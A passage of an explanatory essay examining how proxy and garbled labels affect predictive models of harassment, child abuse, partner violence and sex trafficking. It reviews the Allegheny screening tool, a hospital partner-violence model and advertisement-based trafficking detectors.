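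I think the evidence of isolation is weaker than it looks. These estimates use about seven surveyed workers per team, but the teams had 53 members on average. If 7.7% of workers experienced sexual harassment, a team of 53 would have about four victims. A woman who was the only victim among the seven surveyed may well have had other victims on her team.

### Whether a higher rate is a truer one

Nobody knows how many of the garment workers had experienced harassment. Researchers who compare survey methods often assume that whichever produces more admissions is more accurate. This "more is better" assumption fails if a method also makes innocent people look guilty.

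Confusion could cause this. Of the workers who got the garbled questions, 8.8% misunderstood at least one of two statements about how the system worked. If all of them had answered at random, about half would have said "yes", adding about four points to each estimate, which is almost the whole effect. Boudreau and colleagues therefore recounted with every harassment answer from these workers set to "no", and garbling still raised reports by 3.6 to 3.8 points.

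Boudreau and colleagues also checked whether workers might be using the cover of garbling to get rid of a supervisor and take the job. Factories usually want supervisors to have at least eight years of schooling, but workers who met that standard did not respond more strongly to garbling in any consistent way. The explanation of garbling may also have reassured workers, since it included a statement that reporting was safe. In that case, workers who heard it should also have reported more on a fourth sensitive question, about supervisors obstructing leave requests, which interviewers asked everyone directly, but they did not. Boudreau and colleagues still can't rule out reassurance, and they suggest repeating the experiment with only one automatic "yes" per hundred answers.

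*An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) compared survey answers with actual election results. In 2011, Mississippi voters rejected a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before had suggested that it would pass, and many opponents had apparently hidden their views. The researchers surveyed 2,655 people in 19 counties whom public records listed as having voted. In those counties, 65.3% of votes were against the amendment, but when asked directly, only about 30% of respondents said they had voted against it.

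The interviewer used a coin with 943 respondents, who were to say "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted for the amendment, and "no" otherwise. About 68.4% of those who answered said "yes". The coin acts like garbling with q at 50%, so the same formula gives (0.684 − 0.5)/0.5, or 37% in favour and 63% against. That is within about two points of the true result.

The coin did not work quite as planned. When interviewers later asked how a practice toss had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads. If the excess over the expected 50% came from people who never tossed a coin and just answered as if it had landed heads, the estimate of votes against the amendment falls to 54.9%, still much closer to the truth than the direct answers.

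I see a bigger problem in applying the result to abuse or harassment. The coin protected people who said "yes", but in Mississippi the embarrassing answer was "no", so anyone who followed the instructions and said "no" revealed that they had voted against the amendment. People who ignored the coin and said "no" to be safe would also have moved the estimate towards the truth, whereas in a harassment survey they would move it away. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked whether cautious "no" answers explained the method's success and found no sign of it across counties. Even so, their study is better evidence that a coin can reduce bias than that it makes people willing to give an incriminating answer.

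A total can also be correct only because errors cancel out: some guilty people deny the truth, and some innocent people are counted as guilty. Researchers have found the second error in the crosswise model, a version of randomised response that needs no coin. The respondent considers a sensitive statement and a harmless one, such as "my mother was born in January", and says only whether both have the same answer. Someone who is confused and picks at random has a 50% chance of giving either response, so the formula counts that person as half a positive case. If nobody has the trait but a tenth of respondents answer at random, the estimate will be 5%.

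*Evaluating Sensitive Question Techniques* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2016) found that a promising version of the crosswise model produced a substantial number of false positives, which several earlier validation studies could not have detected. *False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (Wolter and Diekmann, 2021) raises the same concern about comparisons that treat a higher rate as proof of accuracy. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (2021) found that the crosswise model's advantage over direct questions was smaller in general populations than among highly educated groups such as students. Hard garbling is probably less vulnerable, because respondents only have to answer an ordinary question, but no study described here has checked it against known answers.

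List experiments also hide individual answers without a coin toss. One random group receives a list of harmless statements, and another receives the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many apply to them, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates how common the sensitive trait is. In Mississippi, list experiments reduced the average error across counties from 24 points to 15, while randomised response reduced it to 4. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (An and Liu, 2020) tested list experiments from five published articles and found that most violated the method's basic assumptions.

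### What garbled answers can train

Garbled labels are wrong more often than many hospital charts, but the survey's designer knows exactly how often the system changed a "no" to a "yes". Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss for noisy labels needs that rate. With q at 20%, a recorded "yes" counts as one positive, and a recorded "no" counts as 1.25 negatives and minus 0.25 positives. In the hospital's survey of 1,000 women, the 280 recorded "yes" answers and 720 recorded "no" answers add up to 100 positives and 900 negatives, which are the true counts.

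A developer can therefore train a program on garbled answers to estimate how risk varies with people's features. Rosenfeld and colleagues similarly used the coin answers to predict votes from voters' characteristics and to produce estimates for each county. Garbled answers can also test a program. If it flags 100 women and the survey records "yes" for 60 of them, its estimated precision is (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80, or 50%, with a margin of about 12 points.

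The correction removes only the noise that the system added. A woman who still says "no" out of fear remains a false negative, and comparisons between groups can be wrong if some groups trust the system more than others. Garbling raised reports of threats by about 12 points among the male garment workers and 3 points among the women. The men may have been hiding more threats, or the women may still not have felt safe enough to report them.

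The labels are also too unreliable to judge an individual case. With q at 20% and physical harassment at 5.7%, a recorded "yes" has only a 23% chance of being real. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that a company could respond by sending the supervisor to a training seminar or reviewing his conduct more closely, but not by firing him. If the system surveys the same worker three times, drawing new random numbers each time, and records "yes" every time, the chance that she means it rises to about 88%. That helps the company identify real cases, but it also helps a supervisor who sees the records identify who reported him.

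In a hospital, garbling would make a chart nearly useless for treatment, because the doctor could not tell which patients needed help. It also protects only the record, so it would not help a woman whose violent husband is listening when she says "yes". A hospital would therefore need to keep a garbled survey separate from its charts, and still talk with each woman in private so that she could ask for help.

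## The case for predicting a recorded outcome instead: child abuse and partner violence

A garbled survey can show how common violence is, but it can't help a hotline worker decide whether to send someone to a particular family's home. Many agencies therefore use a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the true one. They reason that staff will make these decisions anyway, usually in a hurry, and that the agency already has years of records on some outcome that often follows serious harm. A model that predicts that outcome may improve on unaided judgement even if its training data include no confirmed cases of abuse.

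The best-known example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Its child-protection hotline received 15,768 reports in 2017, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Erin Dalton, the department's director, argues in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that nobody should have to make that many decisions a year on such imperfect information.

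Before the county had a model, staff could look up a family's history but had no consistent way to weigh it. Researchers later ran the model on old reports. Staff had dismissed the reports on about one in four of the children the model put in the highest-risk group, and had investigated 48% of those in the lowest. Among the children staff investigated, half of the highest-risk group went into foster care within two years, compared with 1% of the lowest. These figures suggest that staff often investigated the wrong families, if foster care is a good guide to which families needed investigating.

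### Two recorded outcomes, neither of them abuse

The county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. It uses records of child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and publicly funded mental-health care to give each child in a report a score from 1 to 20. State law requires an investigation when someone alleges abuse or severe neglect, so the tool guides decisions only on the remaining reports, which mostly concern less severe neglect.

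The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if staff dismissed the first report (re-referral), and whether the child would go into foster care within two years if staff investigated (placement).

A re-referral depends on whether anyone sees the child and decides to call. A parent in a custody dispute may call repeatedly about a child nobody has harmed, and nobody may call about a child whose family keeps them out of sight. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the developers dropped re-referral as an outcome from the tool's second version partly because of custody disputes. Reporting was also the stage where Black children were most overrepresented. When the developers compared the re-referral and placement scores with hospital injuries, the re-referral scores added nothing to the placement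 scores.

Placement is a firmer sign of danger, but it also depends on what the agency does. For families that the agency investigates,

P(placed | x) = P(harm | x) × P(placed | harm, x) + P(no harm | x) × P(placed | no harm, x).

In the hospital example, the last term was zero because nobody entered the record falsely. Here it may not be, because a court can remove a child from a home where no serious harm would have occurred. In an invented example, an agency investigates 1,000 families in each of two districts, and 100 families in each are seriously harming a child. In the first district, it removes children from 60 of the harmful homes and 45 of the others. In the second, where it is more cautious about removal, the figures are 40 and 9. The placement rates are 10.5% and 4.9%, so a model trained on placements would rate families in the first district as more than twice as dangerous.

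The developers trained the second version only on the 45,801 of 82,211 records in which staff had investigated the child's family. This avoids assuming that children were safe in families that staff didn't investigate. But the tool also scores the kinds of families that staff used to dismiss, and those scores are reliable only if those families resemble investigated families with the same features.

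The second version has an AUC of 0.76. The developers reported 0.77 to 0.78 for the first version, but the county later corrected this to 0.70 because some siblings appeared in both the training set and the test set. All these figures measure how well the tool predicts foster care.

Critics object that the tool merely predicts the agency's own decisions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replies that a judge orders each placement after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. That makes placement more independent than a caseworker's opinion, but judges see only the families that the agency brings to court. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that the tool may be predicting how the system responds rather than the risk of harm, and looked for evidence outside the agency.

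### Checking the scores against hospital injuries

The developers matched the county's reports to the records of the children's hospital that most local families use. Their comparison, published in 2020, covered 47,305 children reported between April 2010 and May 2016. The table shows how many children per 100 had each kind of hospital visit.

| Reason for the visit | Highest-scoring 5% | Lowest-scoring half |
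|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The researchers also looked at cancer visits, since abuse does not cause cancer. If high-scoring children simply went to hospital more often, they should have had more cancer visits too, but the researchers found no association. Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* reports a similar pattern in San Diego for another model trained on agency records.

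This is good evidence that the scores carry information about harm, at least among children whom someone has already reported. It cannot show how the tool would rate children whom nobody reports. Most of the tool's cases involve neglect, and injuries are a poor measure of it. The hospital records are also not fully independent of the agency's, because doctors must report suspected abuse, and a report can lead to a placement. Even in the highest-scoring group, 98 of every 100 children had no recorded injury from abuse.

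The tool's scores also appear to be less informative about Black children. In the 2019 report, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared high-risk referrals with all others. The odds of a later visit for an abusive injury were 1.60 times as high after a high-risk referral among non-Black children, but only 1.23 times as high among Black children. The cancer check was also less reassuring in that report. Among non-Black children, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk referral, about the same increase as for abusive injuries. Cancer is rare, so this may be chance, but part of the link between high-risk referrals and injuries in that group may come from how often families use the hospital.

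Training a model directly on hospital diagnoses would avoid relying on the agency's decisions, but doctors rarely record maltreatment and miss many cases. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* studied models that used only records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It found low-to-moderate accuracy and advised against replacing human judgement with the models.

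### A randomised trial of a similar tool

The strongest evidence for using a proxy comes from a Colorado county, where the same developers had built another tool that predicts foster care. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. The teams could see the tool's scores for about half of the households, chosen at random, and worked as before for the rest.

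Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. Children in the first group had 21% fewer injury admissions, although a difference at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect (p = 0.068). An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. The group also had 16% fewer visits with an explicit maltreatment code, but these visits were too rare for the researchers to distinguish the difference from no effect.

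The result would have looked much weaker if the county had judged the tool by re-referrals, which fell by only about 5%, a statistically insignificant change. Grimon and Mills think re-referrals are a noisy measure because they depend on who is in contact with the family. Reports from the police fell and reports from schools rose, though both changes could be due to chance.

Teams that saw the scores seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the high-scoring ones. The tool summarised a family's past contact with the agency and did not use the current allegation. The teams' notes suggest that this summary made it easier for them to discuss what had changed. In simulations, social workers with the tool also did better than the tool alone.

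The trial therefore supports giving a score to people who have information the model lacks, but it offers little support for basing decisions on the score alone. Allegheny's second version comes closer to doing that, since staff must investigate families above a certain score unless a supervisor overrides the rule in writing.

Staff may also ignore a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their view, they usually kept their view and said the tool relied too heavily on the family's history.

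### Objections to the Allegheny tool

The most detailed criticism comes from an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), described in the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*. The auditors point out that the tool helps create the outcome its developers judge it by. A high score leads to an investigation, an investigation can lead to a placement, and the placement counts as a correct prediction. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), which the county commissioned, has a related weakness. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action, and a decision to dismiss as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months.

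Screeners see one result per household, based on its highest-scoring child. The auditors found that, under the county's rules, the tool labelled 33% of Black households as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Features such as juvenile probation records contribute to this gap. A record for anyone in the household can raise the score, and 27% of Black households had one, compared with 9% of others. When the auditors retrained the model without those records, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. This AUC measures how well the model predicts foster care, which is a proxy for abuse. As Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed for arrests, a feature can improve predictions of the proxy while making predictions of the truth worse.

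Mental-health records raise a similar problem because they cover only publicly funded services. A parent's private therapy does not appear in the county's data, while a poorer parent with the same illness who uses public services may get a higher score. The auditors found that, among people identical on every other feature, those whose alleged perpetrator had such a record scored up to three points higher. HRDAG (2023) notes that the US Department of Justice also became concerned about the tool's effect on parents with disabilities.

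The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published. Two of the tool's developers responded on race in a paper with another economist, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023). They found that the tool reduced racial disparities in decisions about whom to investigate. This can be true even if the audit is right, because the auditors measured the scores and the developers measured what staff did with them. Staff may have treated families even less equally without the tool. But a smaller racial gap in investigations does not show that staff are now investigating the families where children are in danger.

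The county still uses the tool. Its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the score estimates how likely a child is to be "experiencing harm" within two years. An earlier version of the page said that the score predicted removal from the home, and a review of the evidence by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) also gave court-ordered removal as the outcome. Unless the county has since changed what the model predicts, the page now describes a prediction of removal as a prediction of harm.

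### A hospital model for partner violence

*Leveraging multimodal machine learning for accurate risk identification of intimate partner violence* (Gu, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that looks for partner violence in women's medical records. Its positive cases were 841 women who enrolled at a hospital's domestic-abuse centre between 2017 and 2022, excluding 2020, after coming forward themselves or being referred by a clinician. The model therefore learned what distinguishes women who reach the centre, whereas PURPLE uses recorded diagnoses to compare how common violence is in different groups.

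For comparison, the researchers selected 5,212 women of similar age and ethnicity from the same hospital, leaving out anyone with a diagnosis of abuse. Nobody established that these women were safe, so the group may include some who had told no one about a violent partner.

Gu and colleagues trained on 80% of the women and tested on the rest. They removed abuse diagnoses from the features and the reason for the scan from X-ray reports, since it might mention "assault". Their best model combined tables of diagnoses, medicines and visits with the text of doctors' and social workers' notes, and reached an AUC of 0.88.

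The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the work, reported this as 88% accuracy in *AI tool predicts patients at risk of intimate partner violence* (2026), but accuracy is a different measure. At the cut-off the researchers chose, the model correctly classified at least 73% of the cases and at least 73% of the comparison women. If both figures were 73% and a tenth of a hospital's patients had a violent partner, the model would flag 73 abused women and 243 others in every 1,000, a precision of 23%.

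Those figures were calculated as if every label were correct. Suppose 5% of the comparison women were being abused but hadn't disclosed it. If their records look like those of the women at the centre, Jain and colleagues' correction raises the AUC from 0.88 to 0.90. But women who stay silent may have quite different records. In the worst case, the model can't distinguish them from women who aren't abused. If only a quarter of abused women are like those at the centre, the true AUC is then about 0.60 (0.25 × 0.88 + 0.75 × 0.50), although the measured AUC would still be 0.88.

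Gu and colleagues recognised this risk and tested the model on women who had a diagnosis of abuse but had never enrolled at the centre. The AUC was 0.84 for these women and 0.82 for women enrolled at a second hospital's centre. The first result shows that the model does not depend on enrolment alone, but a doctor had found out about the violence in those cases too. The researchers acknowledge that women reluctant to disclose or seek help are underrepresented, and they want the model tested on the general population of female patients before any hospital uses it.

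The most striking claim is that the model can detect violence years in advance. Among women who enrolled in 2023, it flagged 80.6% before they enrolled, by an average of 3.7 years. The researchers counted from the first day the model flagged a woman, and it made a new prediction on every day she had contact with the hospital. A woman with many visits therefore has many chances to be flagged. If a model wrongly flagged women without violent partners on 27% of their visits, and each visit were independent, 96% of those women would be flagged at least once in ten visits. Real visits are not independent, so the true share would be lower, but the early-detection figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the comparison women were flagged at least once.

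It is also unclear what the model detected so early. The researchers labelled every visit by a woman in the positive group as a case of violence, including visits years before she enrolled. Her partner may already have been violent then, or the model may have picked up traits of patients who later seek help. One clue is that frequent mammograms and cervical screening lowered the predicted risk. Gu and colleagues suggest that women who attend these appointments have better access to care and less fear of doctors. A woman who attends every appointment but hides the violence could therefore get a low score.

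Gu and colleagues want the model to prompt a clinician to start a supportive conversation, rather than to diagnose anyone. The clinician would offer help whether or not the patient says anything about violence. Bharti Khurana, who led the research, told the NIH that the goal is "never to force disclosure". This approach makes a false alarm less harmful, as long as the clinician speaks to the patient alone and her partner cannot see the flag. But it also means the hospital often won't learn whether a flag was right. To measure how well the model works, the hospital would need a separate source of evidence, such as a confidential survey.

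### Three questions to ask of a proxy

Anyone who wants to judge a proxy can ask who creates the record, what else can cause it, and whether its errors differ between groups. The table applies these questions to the outcomes in Allegheny and in the hospital model.

| Recorded outcome | Who creates the record | What else can cause it | How errors may differ between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| New report about a child | Teachers, police, doctors, relatives and neighbours | A custody dispute | Families in frequent contact with officials attract more reports |
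| Foster placement | The agency and a judge | Poor housing, or an agency quick to remove children | Some families are more likely to face investigation for the same conduct |
| Hospital injury | Hospital staff | An accident | Some families use other hospitals or avoid doctors |
| Enrolment at an abuse centre | The woman, often with a clinician | Earlier violence that has now ended | Women who fear losing their children may stay away |

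A proxy that misses most true cases still ranks people correctly if it has no false positives and the constant-disclosure assumption holds. The third question is therefore usually the most important, and researchers cannot answer it from the proxy alone.

To answer it, an analyst needs a better measure of the truth for some people in each group, from a gold-standard sample or at least from records that someone else keeps. The analyst can then compare people with the same score across groups. Suppose 20 of every 100 high-scoring children in one group turn out to have been harmed, but only 10 in another. Children with the same score are then twice as likely to have been harmed in the first group, and investigators who use a single cut-off will visit too many families in the second. The overall AUC can be high despite this difference.

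The outside measure must also be about equally accurate in both groups. If doctors suspect abuse more readily when a child is poor, hospital records will seem to confirm a model that makes the same mistake. The check is even weaker when the person who creates the proxy has no contact with the subject, such as an expert who rates a sex advertisement for signs of trafficking.

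## The case that some hidden facts cannot be predicted: human trafficking

For more than a decade, researchers have tried to help police find trafficking victims by searching online advertisements for sex. American federal law defines sex trafficking as using force, fraud or coercion to get someone to sell sex, or getting anyone under 18 to sell sex at all. Many people who advertise on escort websites do so by choice, and some advertisements are scams. Luca Giommoni, a criminologist at Cardiff University, argued in 2024 that nobody can identify trafficking from these advertisements alone.

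The true label usually depends on whether the person agreed to sell sex. Ramchandani, Bastani and Wyatt (2025) acknowledge in *Unmasking Human Trafficking Risk in Commercial Sex Supply Chains with Machine Learning* that an advertisement does not reveal this. A woman whose partner beats her may arrive at a hospital with a suspicious fracture, but a trafficked woman's advertisement contains only words and pictures meant to sell her, often chosen by the trafficker. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *T-NET*, cite victims who had no say in the wording. If traffickers and independent sex workers write the same kind of advertisement, a larger dataset or a better program will not tell them apart.

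### How researchers label the advertisements

Researchers who build a trafficking detector usually collect advertisements from websites, label them, train a program on the labels and report how well it reproduces the labels on new advertisements. They rarely know which advertisements involve trafficking, so they base the labels on a proxy.

Some researchers ask experts to read the advertisements and rate how suspicious each one is. Tong and colleagues did this in 2017 for a dataset called Trafficking-10k, which others have since used to train their own programs.

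Others write rules based on indicators, or "red flags". Nair and colleagues did this because investigators can take months or years to establish a single definitive label. One of their rules counts a group of near-identical advertisements as trafficking if it names four or more people. In *On the Challenges of Creating Datasets for Analyzing Commercial Sex Advertisements*, Rivas, Cerny and colleagues (2024) started with five million advertisements and inferred risk from signs such as locations more than 300 miles apart.

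A shared phone number can also supply the label. In *The Trafficker's Pitch*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collected job advertisements, mainly from Chinese- and Russian-language websites for people seeking work in the United States. They labelled a job "risky" if its phone number also appeared on an escort website, and "safe" otherwise. They removed the phone numbers and trained a set of programs to predict the label from the remaining text. They report a precision of 99% and conclude that nearly all flagged advertisements contain "true trafficking-related content".

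A phone number match does not show that anyone was coerced. The program rated 9,558 of 16,041 massage jobs as risky, but a massage parlour that sells sex may use the same phone number to attract clients and recruit willing staff. Many jobs that openly involved sex work also counted as risky. Zhou and colleagues left those jobs out of part of their analysis because the work matched the job description, which made deception hard to identify.

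Zhou and colleagues recognise that their label does not measure trafficking directly. As a check, they had people look through 420 of the advertisements for known indicators of trafficking, such as a vague job description or a promise of high pay. At least one appeared in 95.6% of the risky advertisements and 5.3% of the safe ones. But these indicators are also a proxy for trafficking, and may be no better than the label. Volodko, Cockbain and Kleinberg, whom Zhou and colleagues cite for the indicators, found at least one in 98.4% of 430 job advertisements on a Lithuanian website for people seeking work abroad (*"Spotting the Signs" of Trafficking Recruitment Online*, 2020). They suggest that some indicators may simply be common in that job market.

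### How a detector can match its labels and find nobody

Suppose a website carries 10,000 escort advertisements, and 500 of them involve trafficking. (The figures are invented. Researchers estimate total numbers of victims from overlapping lists of known cases, but those lists do not give the share of advertisements.)

1. Experts believe that the phrase "new in town" is a sign of trafficking, and they rate every advertisement that contains it as suspicious.
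2. Traffickers and independent workers use the phrase equally often, in 20% of their advertisements. The experts therefore rate 2,000 advertisements as suspicious, and 100 of those involve trafficking.
3. A program learns from the ratings. On new advertisements of the same kind, it flags 2,000, of which the experts independently rate 1,900 as suspicious. Its precision and recall against the ratings are both 95%, and it agrees with the experts on 98% of all advertisements.
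4. If the program's few disagreements with the experts are also unrelated to trafficking, about 100 of its 2,000 flags are correct. That is 5%, the same as picking advertisements at random.

The test would not reveal the problem. A program that agrees with its labels 98% of the time has a true accuracy within two percentage points of the labels' accuracy. Here the experts' ratings are correct for 77% of the advertisements, which is worse than the 95% they would get by calling every advertisement innocent. Using several experts per advertisement would not help if they all learned the same red flags.

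The gains Nair and colleagues report have the same limit. Their program, T-Net, looks at groups of similar advertisements and the contact details that connect them. On average, it scored 7% higher than its rivals on F1, which combines precision and recall. The test used 10,199 real advertisements that the researchers' collaborators had labelled by hand as trafficking, spam or independent sex work. T-Net therefore reproduced the collaborators' judgements better than its rivals did. This would mean that it also finds more victims if those judgements were accurate, but the paper does not compare them with the outcomes of investigations.

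T-Net learned from rules rather than from those hand-made labels. On average, each rule labeled only 10.7% of the real advertisements, and its labels were 53% accurate. Learning anything useful from such poor labels is a technical achievement. Nair and colleagues also tested T-Net on artificial data. They had a language model write 7,236 advertisements, then inserted the keywords that their rules treat as signs of trafficking. A high score on those data shows that a program can recover the rules, but the rules may have little to do with how traffickers write.

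Natarajan and colleagues' correction for noisy labels is little help here, because the field lacks the advertisements with known true labels needed to estimate how often experts are wrong.

### What the red flags are worth

In 2021, Giommoni and Ikwu searched 17,362 British advertisements for ten indicators of trafficking. About 81% had at least one, 1.7% had three or more, and none had five or more. Earlier research on 1,436 advertisements in Hawaii found at least one indicator in 82% and three or more in 26%.

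An officer who treated a single indicator as suspicious would have to investigate about four in five advertisements in both the British and Hawaiian samples. If the officer required at least three indicators, they would pick about 300 advertisements from the British sample and about 370 from the Hawaiian one, although the British sample is twelve times as large. Trafficking may be more common in Hawaii, but different advertising habits or a different way of counting indicators could also explain the gap. In 2021, Giommoni and Ikwu thought that counting indicators was an effective way to pick out suspicious cases for closer checks, but Giommoni later became much more sceptical.

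*Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (Lugo-Graulich, 2022) provides the best test of individual indicators. The research team gathered 1,586 advertisements from 318 cases that police in seven American states had investigated. For many of the cases, the team could read the police and prosecution files and decide whether the facts met the federal definition of trafficking. In total, 79% of the advertisements belonged to trafficking cases, 9% did not, and 12% were unclear.

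The team tested 27 possible indicators. The table shows some of the results for advertisements other than those for massage.

| What the advertisement contains | Association with trafficking |
|---|---|
| A disguised phone number, for example with some digits spelled out | Almost 12 times as likely |
| The ethnicity of the person advertised | Over 5 times as likely |
| Assurances that the person is trustworthy | Over 4 times as likely |
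| Language suggesting youth | Over 4 times as likely, but possibly because police search for it |
| Language about travel, such as "new in town" | Over 70% less likely |
| Requirements that clients must meet | No reliable association |
| More than one person | No reliable association |
| A photograph of someone who looks suspiciously young | 3 to 4 times as common when the case was not trafficking or was unclear |

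A focus group of mostly police and prosecutors was surprised that so many familiar red flags failed to predict trafficking, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024). The results also cast doubt on some labels used in research. Rivas and colleagues treated long distances between locations as a sign of risk, but in the case files, language about travel was a sign of lower risk. Lugo-Graulich concludes that earlier studies had a validity problem if they relied on expert ratings without evidence from outside the advertisement, and cites Tong and colleagues' work as an example.

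Four indicators in the study did predict trafficking, which is some evidence that the advertisements contain a signal. But police had chosen some of these cases because of the same indicators, as Lugo-Graulich acknowledges, and this could distort the results in either direction.

For example, suppose young-looking photographs appear in 20% of all trafficking advertisements and 10% of the others. Police find some victims through relatives or arrests, whatever their photographs look like. If police investigate independent workers mainly because a photograph looks young, most of the innocent advertisements in their files will have such a photograph. A young-looking photograph will then seem to be evidence against trafficking in the files, even though it is twice as common in trafficking advertisements on the website. Investigators told the research team that a young-looking photograph was one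 of their main reasons for choosing an advertisement, so their choices may partly explain the reversed result.

Even a strong indicator produces many false alarms if trafficking is uncommon. The figures in the first rows of the table come from a logistic regression, which compares odds rather than probabilities. On the invented website, suppose 200 of the 500 trafficking advertisements disguise the phone number, which is odds of 2 to 3. If the odds for the other 9,500 are a twelfth of that, about 500 of them also disguise it. Police who followed up all 700 would find trafficking behind 29% of them, almost six times the rate from picking advertisements at random, but the other 71% would be false alarms.

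### When an investigation leaves the label uncertain

An investigation does not always establish whether someone was trafficked. Freeman, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level*, note that victims often deny being trafficked because of fear or trauma. Court outcomes are also unreliable labels, because convictions often require a victim to testify and prosecutors may settle for a lesser charge.

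One of Lugo-Graulich's case studies shows that even a solved case can be hard to label. A woman was selling sex independently in Dallas when a man saw her advertisements and recruited her. She travelled with him, left and worked independently for about nine months, then went back to him. He took all her earnings and became violent. Police learned about him when they interviewed her in jail, where she was held for a separate offence. He was arrested for trafficking but pleaded guilty to promoting prostitution.

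Two other women worked for the same man, and police did not consider them trafficked. The case file contained 46 advertisements, and the research team could not tell which were for the victim. A dataset that gave all 46 the same label would almost certainly mislabel some. The victim's situation also changed over time, so two advertisements for her could have different true labels.

### Search tools for investigators

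Some developers have accepted much of this criticism and built different tools. *Always Lurking* (Hundman, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector developed for Memex, an American military research programme that developed specialised search tools. Police gave the team phone numbers and other details from suspected trafficking cases, which they used to find positive examples. Confirmed negatives were scarce, so they picked groups of advertisements at random and assumed that few involved trafficking.

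The positive examples came from the areas where cooperating police worked, while the negatives came from everywhere, so a program could score well by learning the names of those areas. The mix of websites also differed, with 52% of the positive advertisements coming from Backpage, then a major site for escort advertisements, compared with 45% of the negatives.

Hundman and colleagues proposed choosing new negatives with the same mix of places and websites as the positives, or deleting the features that revealed the label. They also wanted to keep copies of an advertisement from appearing in both the training and test sets, because a program could then score well by memorizing them. Copying is very common. When Rivas and colleagues removed duplicates, their dataset shrank from five million advertisements to about 516,000.

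These steps remove the biases that researchers know about, but they can't correct for victims whom police never found. Hundman and colleagues say that only a real investigation can validate a risk score. Police told the team they wanted specific clues rather than a single number, so the researchers began adding indicators to a search system that more than 200 agencies used. These were meant to show an investigator why an advertisement stood out.

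A visible indicator is easier to question than a score, but it can still be wrong. Two of the indicators, movement between cities and several women in one advertisement, did not predict trafficking in Lugo-Graulich's later study.

The search system is more useful when an investigator already has a lead. An officer who knows a victim's phone number can find other advertisements that use it, see where the trafficker took her and collect evidence for a trial. None of this requires a program to guess who is a victim. Hundman and colleagues credit the Memex tools with at least three prosecutions and the rescue of more than 25 victims.

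Freeman and colleagues also link advertisements instead of classifying them. Their program matches phone numbers, text and images across websites, then removes links that probably arose because someone copied a popular picture or phrase. Police and charities have used the results in operations that identified more than 60 people the researchers call potential victims. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) links advertisements by writing style, aiming to help police set priorities rather than to identify trafficking directly.

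These are real achievements, but the numbers don't measure how well the tools identify victims. They don't include how many people police investigated without finding trafficking, or how many victims police would have found without the tools.

Ranking leads is also much easier than identifying victims. In the example of disguised phone numbers, a list on which 29% of the entries involve trafficking would be a big improvement for a team that now searches at random, but a very poor basis for telling a particular woman that she is a victim or for arresting her companion. The National Institute of Justice accepts using indicators to generate leads, but says that police need other evidence to establish trafficking.

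### Predicting deceptive recruitment instead

Ramchandani and colleagues agree that advertisements for sex do not show whether someone has consented, so they looked at how people enter the sex trade. Their program searches for any organisation that recruits people for one kind of work but sells another, such as one that recruits models in one city and advertises sex in another. They treat this pattern as a sign of high trafficking risk and use it to map likely routes between places where people are recruited and places where sex is sold.

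About one in 2,000 posts is a recruitment post, according to a talk by Bastani, one of the researchers. A person who labelled posts at random would read thousands to find a handful, so the researchers used active learning, in which the program repeatedly chooses the posts that would be most useful for a person to label next. In simulations, their version was better than existing ones at finding the most important parts of the trafficking network.

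The new target is closer to the legal definition of trafficking than most red flags are. Fraud is one of the things that turn commercial sex into trafficking under that definition, and a false job offer is direct evidence of fraud. A researcher can also check part of the label by comparing the two advertisements, without asking a frightened person to testify.

But the label requires a guess about what happened between the job offer and the sale of sex. A business that sells sex may need a genuine receptionist, or may tell applicants the truth before they accept. The method will also miss a woman whose boyfriend forces her to sell sex, since he never had to advertise a job, and a trafficker who recruits openly for sex work and later uses violence to stop people leaving.

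The paper describes its results only as risk and likely routes. INFORMS's *Unmasking Human Trafficking*, a press release from the paper's publisher, says that the researchers uncovered patterns linking deceptive job offers to trafficking networks. The simulations support the narrower claim that the program finds suspicious recruitment efficiently. To show that the routes are real, investigators would have to follow some of them and find out what happened to the people who answered the offers.

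### What a false alarm costs

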